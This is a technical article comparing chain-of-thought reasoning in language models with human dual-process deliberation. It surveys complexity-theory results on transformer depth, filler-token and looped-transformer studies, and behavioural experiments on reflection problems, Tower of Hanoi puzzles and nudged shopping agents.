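Describing answers as intuitive or deliberate doesn't explain why "10 cents" is tempting. If fast answers are amortized, a tempting error should be the right answer to a more common problem. "10 cents" is right if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1. A model trained heavily on problems in which one item costs a dollar *more* than the other should then make the opposite error, and begin to answer "5 cents" even when the bat simply costs a dollar.

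Under the usual analogy, writing out steps should help most on problems with a tempting wrong answer, while under the amortized reading it should help most on problems that were rare in training, whether or not they have a tempting wrong answer. An experiment could vary these two properties separately. It could also train copies of a model on urn problems with different mixtures of wheels and urns, then test whether the mixture affects whether their direct answers neglect the prior or the evidence. If limited capacity causes these errors, larger models should make both less often.

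Another prediction is that a model sampling from the right posterior should approach the correct probability at roughly the rate of ordinary sampling, in which halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. If its answers instead settled on a wrong value, or became more confident without becoming more accurate, the extra text would not be performing the inference the problem requires.

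Finally, people and language models should differ in how earlier answers affect later ones. People's earlier inferences influenced their later ones even when the new question did not refer back to them. A model's earlier answers can influence later ones within the same conversation because they remain in the text it reads. They should have no effect in a separate conversation if the weights are the same and the model has no stored notes.

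## Mathematical results: what one forward pass can compute and what written steps add

Writing out steps gives a language model more computation with which to reach an answer, though it does not always improve the answer. Computer scientists have proved results about what this extra computation makes possible. They treat the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, as an abstract computer and ask which problems it could solve with ideal weights.

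### A fixed number of layers

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, attention gathers information for each position from earlier positions, and a small network then processes it. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers, so a model with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of computation whether its input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

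Extra positions help when a problem divides into independent parts, such as counting how often a word occurs, but they help much less when each step depends on the result of the previous one. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) connect this weakness to the transformer's main practical advantage, which is that computers can process all positions at once and so train it on huge amounts of text. They suggest, but don't prove, that any equally parallel network will have similar limits.

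### Threshold circuits

To state the limit exactly, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple units called gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs, such as three, are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve under two restrictions. The longest path through the gates must stay within a fixed length however long the input is, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.

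Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assume that the precision of its numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which for a million tokens means some fixed multiple of 20 bits. Their proof converts the transformer into a circuit. Each layer multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of these, even when a sum covers every position. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole transformer also has fixed depth.

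The result does not depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far more precision than any practical model could use. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a model with lower precision, which uses the same number of bits for inputs of any length and rounds after every addition. They prove that this model falls in a smaller class, whose circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

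TC⁰ is still a large class. It includes multiplying and dividing numbers of any length, which most people can do only slowly and on paper. If widely held conjectures are true, it excludes solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone rearranges them according to a list of moves. The move 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the first two cups and leaves the others in place. Mathematicians call each move a permutation. The task is to work out the combined effect of the whole list.

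| Move | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 5 4 3 | A C B E D |
| 3 1 2 4 5 | B A C E D |

This is easy if the model writes down the order after every move in a chain of thought, because each pass then needs only the latest order and the next move. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are 120 possible moves, so a table with 14,400 entries would cover every case. For a list of a thousand moves, the model repeats the same simple step a thousand times.

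A single pass cannot go through a long list one move at a time, because it would run out of layers. It could save layers by combining moves in pairs. The first two moves in the table have the same effect as the single move 1 3 4 5 2, and the last two the same effect as 5 1 2 4 3. The model can combine both pairs in the same round, then combine the two results in the next. Each round halves the list, so a thousand moves take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would still need more rounds than the model can fit in one pass.

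A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 makes it unlikely that a cleverer method could use the same number of rounds for any list. It shows that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If circuits of fixed depth could track the cups through every list, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most theorists believe that it does not, but nobody has proved this. Li and colleagues' result is therefore conditional. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do the task in one pass for every length, but a transformer that writes one step per move can. The argument works only with five or more cups.

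The limit matters only for lists too long for the model's depth. If one round of pairing took four layers, a 60-layer model could complete 15 rounds, enough for 32,768 moves. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for the cups and every other task a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do. In its experiments, the depth models needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

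### How power grows with the length of the chain

Li and colleagues' proof shows why written steps help. In it, a transformer simulates any circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. Suppose a circuit first computes "not x₁" and then checks whether both that result and x₂ are 1. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate. On the next pass, attention fetches that 1 and the value of x₂, and the model writes 1 again. Each written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can use every layer to continue from it. A circuit with a thousand gates takes a thousand tokens, however deep it is.

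*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a chain of *t* tokens can reproduce *t* steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one change to the tape. To determine what a square of the tape now contains, the model retrieves the latest change to that square from the earlier tokens.

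They also prove limits on what chains of each length can do. The table gives their results for an input of *n* tokens, assuming the usual conjectures.

| Length of the chain | Steps when *n* = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Little more, and no known problem for which it helps |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
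| In proportion to *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Also finding routes through one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | No single figure | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens would take nearly three hours. Their constructions use a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how the model rescales its numbers between layers. Li and colleagues don't make that change, but they allow different weights for each input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of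 thought inside TC⁰, and that transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine.

Very short chains add so little because a circuit of fixed depth can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one whose steps are all correct. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains, but a thousand such tokens can form far too many for this to work.

Longer chains keep adding power beyond that point. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that if a chain is at least as long as the input, raising its length to any power greater than 1 lets transformers solve additional problems. For an input of length *n*, transformers can solve strictly more problems with chains that grow as *n*^1.1 than with chains that grow as *n*. Unlike the result about the cups, this one does not require an unproved conjecture, because it builds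 on a 1965 theorem about Turing machines.

In these results, the important distinction is between chains of written steps that stay short and chains that lengthen with the problem, which is not where the analogy suggests the boundary lies. A model that writes only "Let me see" before its answer gains almost nothing. Among the longer chains, computational power increases gradually with length.

### What training finds

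Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits also apply to trained models, because no training method can find weights that do not exist. The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, so it takes experiments to show whether training finds them.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that, if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length. With a chain of thought, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. They then trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost always right, even on systems of five equations that took roughly 500 tokens to solve. Models that answered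 directly mostly scored below 60 percent, even though some had five layers. A model trained to write out expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

A chain of thought gives a model more to learn from during training, and this, rather than added depth, could explain its advantage. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training some models to predict the running results without feeding those results back in. On permutations of five objects, these models mostly scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing one number out of five. Models that wrote out the running results could do the task well. Adding up numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 7 can be done in parallel, and shallow models did well at it on moderately long inputs even without feeding anything back.

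However, these failures do not directly confirm the theorems, which concern inputs that grow without limit and do not apply to any particular size. A model with ideal weights might well handle five equations in one pass. The same caution applies to Llama 2's failure to learn to answer school mathematics problems without written steps.

### Serial steps and good judgement

One forward pass and many differ in how many steps can follow one another, whether or not the model resembles a person. This is not the same as the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 processing, since the proofs do not involve beliefs, goals, effort or awareness. A model can track cups in a chain of written steps without supposing anything it otherwise represents as false, so the chain may not involve decoupling.

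The limit on what one forward pass can compute has little to do with tempting errors such as GPT-3's answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. The solution takes one subtraction and one halving, which is well within TC⁰ and the depth of any modern model, so a shortage of layers cannot explain the error. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers requires deliberation from almost everyone, but a model can in principle do it in a single pass.

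The limit may not apply to human intuition. The brain has many recurrent connections, which let activity flow through the same circuit repeatedly, while transformers have none within a forward pass. A fast human process could therefore include a variable number of steps.

### Filler tokens

If a chain of thought helps because of its serial steps, replacing its words with a row of dots should remove most of the benefit. Each dot adds some parallel computation because it has its own position in every layer, but dots do not carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. If layer 10 computes something at one dot, a later dot can use it only from layer 11 onwards. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of those tokens grows polynomially with input length, though it can probably solve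 more of the problems in that class.

They demonstrated this with a puzzle. The task is to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits, added column by column, give a sum ending in zero in each column. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. Four numbers make six pairs. The model can add all six pairs at the same time, each at its own dot, and the next layer can check whether another number completes any of them. A small four-layer transformer reached 100 percent accuracy on such puzzles with dots, and failed without them even after training for five times as long. But it learned to use the dots only from worked solutions that divided the puzzle into independent sums, not from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

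Pfau and colleagues reported that the commercial models of 2023 did no better with filler than without it, but larger models now do better with it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and its answer. One of their tasks is a short system of equations. For example, if *a* = 51 and *b* = 2*a* − 21, then *b* is 81 and 3*b* − 79 is 164.

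| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, with its written reasoning turned off | System of equations | 31% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Recalling one number and adding to it | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Recalling two numbers and adding them | 21% | 24% |

None of these models was specially trained to use filler. The gains are compatible with the theory, because each problem takes only a few operations and the models have dozens of layers. DeepSeek V3's internal computation looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over many positions than like written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues also cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions requiring three linked facts.

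Filler tokens can also help smaller models. Jang and colleagues found that they raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by less in larger models. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, about the same as guessing among four options.

If a model does better after writing 200 tokens, some of the improvement may come from the extra token positions rather than the steps written there, which makes it harder to infer deliberation from longer outputs. Researchers can estimate how much comes from the extra positions by giving the same model 200 filler tokens, such as dots, instead.

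### Reasoning without text

Other designs add serial steps without writing words. A model's hidden state is the list of numbers its layers compute at a given position. Normally the model converts the last hidden state into a choice of token, which discards most of the information in it. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a training method from 2024, skips this conversion and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, instead send the hidden states at every position through the same layers repeatedly.

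Chain of thought and looped transformers both return results to an earlier layer, so neither is limited to the fixed depth of a single pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. When the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the input length, looped transformers can compute strictly more than chain of thought can.

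The cups show why. The last column below gives one way of tracking 1,024 moves, if each loop completes one round of pairing.

| Design | What returns to an earlier layer | Serial depth | Tracking 1,024 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Nothing | Fixed | Possible only with enough layers |
| Filler tokens | Nothing | Fixed | Possible only with enough layers |
| Chain of thought | One token per step | Grows with the text | 1,024 written orders |
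| Coconut | One hidden state per step | Grows with the steps | 1,024 hidden orders |
| Looped transformer | The hidden states at all positions | Grows with the loops | 10 loops |

A looped transformer can combine serial and parallel work in a way that a chain of thought cannot, because ten loops can update every position ten times, while ten written tokens can record only ten results.

Whether a looped transformer has System 2 depends on how the term is defined. If System 2 means written reasoning, the model has only System 1, however many times it repeats its layers. If it means serial computation that can grow with the problem, the model has System 2 even when the first token it writes is the answer.

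## Behavioural experiments on language models with and without written reasoning

To test whether written reasoning does for language models what deliberation does for people, researchers have given models some of the problems that psychologists use and compared direct answers with reasoned ones. Written steps give a model more computation, but proofs about computation cannot show whether those steps have the same effects as deliberation.

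### What changes when the participant is a model

An experimenter can forbid a language model to write out steps, ask for them, or change its reasoning setting, and can usually see from the text whether the model complied. This is an advantage over the deadlines and memory loads used with people, which can only make deliberation harder. However, a model that writes no steps may still work through intermediate results in its layers.

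A token limit restricts a model differently from the way a deadline or a memory load restricts a person. A deadline gives people less time to read the question, whereas a model passes the whole question through every layer however many tokens it may write. People who are remembering a pattern of dots still have some working memory left to reason with. A token limit takes away the text where the model would store its steps, but doesn't affect what its layers can hold. It can also cut the model off before it reaches an answer, and the experimenter may then count an unfinished solution as a mistake.

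The two-response design, in which people answer quickly and then again after thinking, is also hard to apply to language models. If a model gives both answers in one conversation, the first becomes part of the input for the second. The model may therefore repeat its first answer, or it may change it because the request to think again suggests that it was wrong. ChatGPT changed its correct count of nines after Gronchi and Perini rejected it.

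Researchers can ask a model for a direct answer and a reasoned answer in separate conversations, so that neither influences the other. People, by contrast, may cling to an answer they have just given. If researchers also turn off the randomness in choosing tokens, each problem has one direct answer and one reasoned answer, and they can sort the problems into the same four patterns as in the human experiments, from wrong both times to right both times. But this procedure compares two settings of a model and does not record a change of mind, because the model has not given the direct answer before it reasons.

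Researchers can use response times to study conflict detection in people, who slow down when a tempting answer conflicts with a rule. This doesn't work for a model's direct answers, because the model spends about the same computation on every token. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the tempting and correct answers in versions of a problem with and without a conflict. But these probabilities also depend on how often particular numbers and phrases occurred in the training text, so a difference between the versions may not be due to the conflict.

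### Reflection problems from GPT-1 to GPT-4

In 2022 and 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems, 50 for each of the three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents. The researchers also recruited 500 people, each of whom answered one problem of each type, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

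The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer. Instead, they gave evasive or irrelevant replies, such as "a lot", or made other mistakes. Tempting answers made up less than 5 percent of replies from the early models, 21 percent from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and 70 to 90 percent from the largest versions. A model apparently has to understand a problem fairly well before it can make the tempting mistake.

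The table compares people with three of the later models. GPT-3-davinci-003 is one of the largest versions of GPT-3, and ChatGPT-3.5 is a version that OpenAI trained further for conversation.

| Who answered | Instruction | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | None | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | Use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
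| ChatGPT-3.5 | None | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | None | about 95% | 0% | about 5% |
| GPT-4 | Give the shortest possible answer, without reasoning | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out reasoning steps only when the researchers told it to, while GPT-4 did so without being told in about 85 percent of its answers. This seems to fit the analogy well, since the model that answered directly made the errors the questions were designed to provoke, and the one that wrote out its reasoning avoided them.

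The last row of the table is evidence against this explanation. If direct answers were biased intuitions, preventing GPT-4 from writing steps should have brought back most of the tempting errors. It brought back only a few, and GPT-4 still did far better than people who could take their time. Without written reasoning, GPT-3-davinci-003 was right 5 percent of the time and GPT-4 was right 88 percent of the time, so the difference must come mainly from what the models had learned.

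ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out reasoning steps in 97 percent of its answers, but its accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers forbade them. Even GPT-4 was only about 7 percentage points more accurate with written steps. It is therefore wrong to equate a model's direct answers with biased intuition. The same is true of people, many of whom give the right answer before they have had a chance to deliberate.

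Written steps made a much larger difference to GPT-3-davinci-003. The share of tempting errors fell by 51 points, while correct answers rose by 23 and other errors by 28. In Stanovich's terms, this resembles a person who suppresses the first response but cannot reliably work out a better one. The steps may not account for the whole change, because the instruction that prompted them, "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", also revealed that the problem calls for a calculation and which method to use. A person who received the same hint would probably do better too. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing this instruction with one that asks for steps without naming a method.

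### Teaching a model better first answers

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3-davinci-003's direct answers by placing solved problems of the same type before each new one.

| Type of problem | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with examples | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and widgets | 2% | 92% | 2 |
| Lily pads | 12% | 92% | 7 |
| Bat and ball | 0% | about 78% | 30 |

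They compare this to a person developing good intuition through practice. The order of difficulty suggests that the model picked up the particular calculation each type of problem requires. In the widget problems, the correct answer is a duration already given in the question, so the model only has to copy it. In the lily-pad problems, it has to subtract one from the total time. The bat-and-ball problems require a subtraction and a halving, and they took the most examples.

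A model could follow these patterns without understanding why they work. The experiment included no problems where the usual trick gives the wrong answer, such as one where the bat costs a dollar rather than a dollar more than the ball.

Semantic illusions, which are less uniform, are questions with a false assumption that people tend to overlook, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). Hagendorff and colleagues used 50 of them, including which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they started a new conversation and asked where the church was. They counted the original answer as a tempting error only if the model then named the right city, which excluded errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

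People identified the false assumption 26 percent of the time and gave the tempting answer 64 percent of the time. GPT-3-davinci-003 identified it in 18 percent of the questions, ChatGPT-3.5 in 74 percent and GPT-4 in 88 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly did so without written reasoning. This is good evidence that a model answering directly can use relevant knowledge to avoid being misled by a question, because one formula can't solve all 50 questions.

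But a model inclined to correct people would also score higher. GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 18 to 54 percent when the researchers told it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, an instruction that reveals what the task is testing. To find out whether a model has become more careful or just more ready to object, researchers would need to mix in valid questions, such as who designed the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona, and count how often it objects to them.

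### Memorised answers and memorised methods

The three original problems and their solutions were probably in the models' training text, which is one reason Hagendorff and colleagues produced new ones. New problems prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it could still use a memorised method. At least three of the 50 bat-and-ball problems have a total of $1.20 and a difference of $1, and differ only in their objects. The 50 problems are therefore closer to repeated trials of a few problems than to 50 separate tests. Some small versions of GPT-3 answered 15 percent of the 150 problems correctly, almost entirely by repeating the most common number in the widget questions.

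This kind of learning spoils an experiment meant to measure how well a model reasons about unfamiliar problems. It is acceptable if the researchers want to know whether a direct answer can be right when a tempting alternative exists, since practice is a legitimate way to learn to answer correctly. On Stanovich's continuum, a person who has learned a method thoroughly can also answer correctly without an override.

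In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on established mathematics tests, using a set of 500 problems and two years of the AIME, an American competition. Because reasoning models write far more, they gave both kinds the same total number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

This rule can help direct answers a great deal. Suppose that one reasoned attempt takes 10,000 tokens and one direct attempt takes 500. The direct model then gets 20 attempts for every reasoned one. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

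1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The comparison shows what a model can produce with a given amount of text, but it doesn't show how often a user would receive a correct answer, because outside an experiment someone would still have to pick out the right answer from the other attempts.

Under this rule, the two kinds of model did about equally well on the 500 problems. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 competition and had a larger lead on the 2025 one. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer problems may have been easier, which would count against the explanation that reasoning helps more as problems get harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training. If so, the ordinary models could have recalled solutions that they could not have worked out, which would have hidden part of the benefit of reasoning.

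### Puzzles of increasing size

To avoid this uncertainty, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat.

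The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning setting, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds failed completely.

The results for small puzzles show that more writing can make answers worse. The reasoning models often found the correct solution early, then explored incorrect ones. People can also replace a right first answer with a wrong one, though this seems to be uncommon in two-response experiments. On medium-sized puzzles, the models usually explored wrong solutions before finding the right one, which is closer to the standard picture, in which deliberation corrects an error. Halimeh and colleagues also cite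 a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that long chains of reasoning can harm decisions in some tasks.

However, the ordinary models also did serial written work on these puzzles. GPT-4 answered the bat-and-ball problem with a single price, but a solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a list of moves, and each move the model writes becomes input for the next. The list therefore works partly as a chain of thought, even when the reasoning setting is off. The experiment compares a model that writes before its list with one that starts the list immediately.

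When the prompt included a solution procedure, the reasoning models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before on both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. Finding a solution should take more work than following one, so this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out long sequences of moves as well as planning them.

### What the puzzle failures measured

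Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. He quoted a model that broke off its list of moves to avoid making it too long. He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did this with very high accuracy, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a reliable estimate.

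The programs show that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could have carried it out. The prompt's wording therefore determines which of these abilities the experiment measures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models have probably seen such programs in training, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

The token limit can't explain most of the failures. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution, but most models failed with fewer than 9 disks. He concluded that they stopped early by choice. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the lists usually contained an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 for 8 disks, which stopping early would not explain.

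A low error rate per move can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse without any change in how the model reasons, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of completing *m* moves is *p*ᵐ. If *p* is 99.7 percent, the model would solve 5 disks 91 percent of the time, 8 disks 46 percent of the time and 10 disks only 5 percent of the time.

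The results do not fit a constant error rate, though, and errors seem to become more likely per move in larger puzzles. A first error at around move 40 implies that roughly 2.5 percent of moves are wrong. At that rate, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after about move 100 with 10. Turning off the randomness in R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse either.

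Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. That limit is approximate because they ran only ten trials for each size, but the result shows that long answers were not the whole problem.

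A model can fail at the Tower of Hanoi by choosing the wrong move or by losing track of where the disks are. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that seems to have lost track. It made the first 22 moves of a 7-disk puzzle correctly, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63 and declared the puzzle complete, although the solution takes 127 moves. *LEAD* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by giving the model the best strategy and requiring it to write both the move and the resulting position at each step. In one condition, the model sees only the current position, so mistakes in its earlier text cannot mislead it.

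The river puzzle had a more basic flaw: with a boat for three people, it has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents, yet the original experiment counted failures on these unsolvable cases as errors. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the result for those models, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

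The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires. Another problem, which Lawsen points out, is that the prompt for the blocks puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but the scoring accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt may have attempted a harder task than the researchers were scoring.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact problem sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models. The tests also compared models only with one another, not with people, who make mistakes in long sequences too. The models' failure to benefit from a supplied procedure is evidence against the idea that a chain of thought reliably follows rules, but not against calling the chain Type 2 processing, because Evans and Stanovich treat rule-following as a common feature of such processing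 and accept that it can be careless.

### Did the models stop trying?

The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which they failed, even though most were still far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as a limit on how well the models can use extra computation.

Gorelik (2025), in *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation*, interprets the drop in tokens on very hard problems as something like a sensible withdrawal of effort. He compares the number of tokens to pupil size, which increases during demanding mental work. In a 1966 experiment, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured people's pupils while they remembered strings of digits. According to Gorelik, the pupils widened up to about six or seven digits, then narrowed when the task became too hard. He argues that people stop making an effort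 when success looks unlikely, and that the models may have learned to do something similar. He presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

The rise and fall in the models' token counts may have a different cause from the similar human curve. Gorelik notes that the token counts peaked at seven or eight disks, close to the human peak for digits. This similarity means little, because a seventh digit adds one item to remember, while a seventh disk adds 64 moves to the solution. Reinforcement learning could also have trained the models to write less on the kinds of problems that longer answers had rarely solved. The models would then appear to give up, but would not need to estimate their chances of success each time.

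Experiments by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are evidence against the idea that the models failed because they stopped too early. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time reduced the work each reply required, but the model still failed at about the same puzzle size. In another experiment, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They kept using many tokens on puzzles they could not solve, often moving back and forth between the same positions, and they began to struggle with only four disks.

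The same researchers suggest that falling token use shows that the model recognises a task as too hard, and that continued token use shows that the paired models recognise it as solvable. If both patterns can count as recognition, neither can test the idea. A better experiment would keep the puzzle the same and vary the penalty for using tokens or the reward for success. A model that weighs the penalty against the reward should then change how much it writes.

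Gorelik also predicts that "rest" periods, such as a pause or a run of easy problems, might restore a model's performance. This is easy to test, but a pause very likely has no effect, because the model's weights and the text it reads are the same afterwards as before. Easy problems might help if they remained in the conversation, but the added text could explain the improvement without any recovery from fatigue.

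### Whether reasoning protects against influence

More recent experiments test practical decisions instead of puzzles. Halimeh and colleagues tested agents, which are language models equipped with software to operate websites. The agents bought groceries from a simulated shop that offered two products in each of six categories. In one version, the shop preselected one product of each pair. In another, it labelled one product "highest customer satisfaction". The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent unaffected by the promotion would choose the promoted product half the time on average.

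Six 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 3,600 shopping trips in total, with reasoning either off or set to high. The table shows how often the models chose the promoted product.

| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 50% | about 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this pattern from dual-process theory. A preselected option supposedly works through automatic processing, so deliberation should weaken its effect. Information about other customers affects a shopper's choice only if the shopper thinks about it, so deliberation should strengthen its effect. Predicting that reasoning will help in one case and not in the other is a stricter test of the analogy than predicting that it will improve everything.

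But the two changes were small compared with the effects of the promotions. Agents that reasoned still accepted the preselected product 86 percent of the time. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in the larger models, and strengthened the effect of customer satisfaction mainly in the smaller ones.

A high satisfaction rating is also much stronger evidence of quality than preselection by the shop. The user had given no other preferences, so choosing the highly rated product may be sensible. An agent that became better at using evidence would therefore show the same pattern, whether or not the two promotions work through different types of processing. Researchers could check this by attaching the social label to a product that is plainly worse by the user's own criteria.

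To support using the reasoning setting as a stand-in for System 1 and System 2, the researchers had the same models count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3 percent with reasoning off to 99.3 percent with high reasoning, mostly because of gains on invented words whose letter counts the models could not have memorised. This confirms that the setting changes performance on a task that people usually have to do deliberately. But the task may be difficult for models for a different reason, since they receive text as tokens, which can hide the individual letters. Even with reasoning off, an agent has to read pages, choose actions and respond to the results, so its decisions involve much more than one forward pass.

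The evidence on people is also unsettled. Halimeh and colleagues cite studies in which people's thinking dispositions and abilities affected how easily such promotions influenced them, and another in which people were equally easy to influence whichever kind of thinking they used. The agents' results match the theory's prediction better than any established finding about people.

### Associations, definitions and gender stereotypes

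Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, compared kinds of knowledge by building networks of words linked by free associations, definitions or categories. For example, "doctor" might link to "hospital" by association, to "medicine" by definition and to "physician" as a synonym. They treated associations as System 1 knowledge, and definitions and categories as System 2 knowledge.

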